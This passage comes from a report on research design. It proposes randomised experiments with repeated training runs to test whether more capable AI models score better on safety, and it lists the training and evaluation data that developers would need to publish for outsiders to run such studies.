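A randomised study would extend Anthropic's grid experiments. The developer would train several copies at each size, randomly assign each copy an amount of safety training, and fix the rules for settings such as the learning rate beforehand. This would prevent engineers from giving the most promising models better training, even unintentionally. Repeated runs matter because results vary by chance, as they did between Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs of each model.

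Suppose safety scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a developer trains five copies for each combination of two sizes and two amounts of RLHF. With these 20 runs, the margin of error would be about ±3.7 points for the effect of size at a fixed amount of RLHF, and about ±5.3 points for the interaction between size and RLHF. The study would easily detect the 24-point interaction in the earlier invented grid, but could miss a 4-point one.

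Even this design can't assign capability directly, because a developer has to raise it by adding parameters, data or reinforcement learning, each of which may affect safety in its own way. Researchers could check for this by reaching the same capability score by two routes, such as a larger model and a smaller one with more pre-training data. If safety changed by the same amount on both routes, capability itself would be a more likely cause.

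### What developers would have to publish

Outsiders can already calculate pooled correlations. To use the stronger designs on commercial models, they would need the following from developers:

- the base model behind each product, with its parameter count, training tokens and compute
- the number of examples and steps in each post-training stage, how far the model moved from its starting point, and what the training rewarded
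- capability and safety scores for the base model and for saved versions before and after each stage
- results for models and versions that the developer withheld from release
- any use of public safety tests, or material resembling them, in training
- which safeguards were active during each test
- answers to individual test questions and results from repeated runs, so that others can estimate the error in each score.

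Scores from before and after safety training would be especially useful, and a developer could publish them without revealing its training data or methods. Outsiders could then see whether more capable models gained more from safety training. To tell whether any larger gains came from capability or from more training, they would still need to know how much training each model received.
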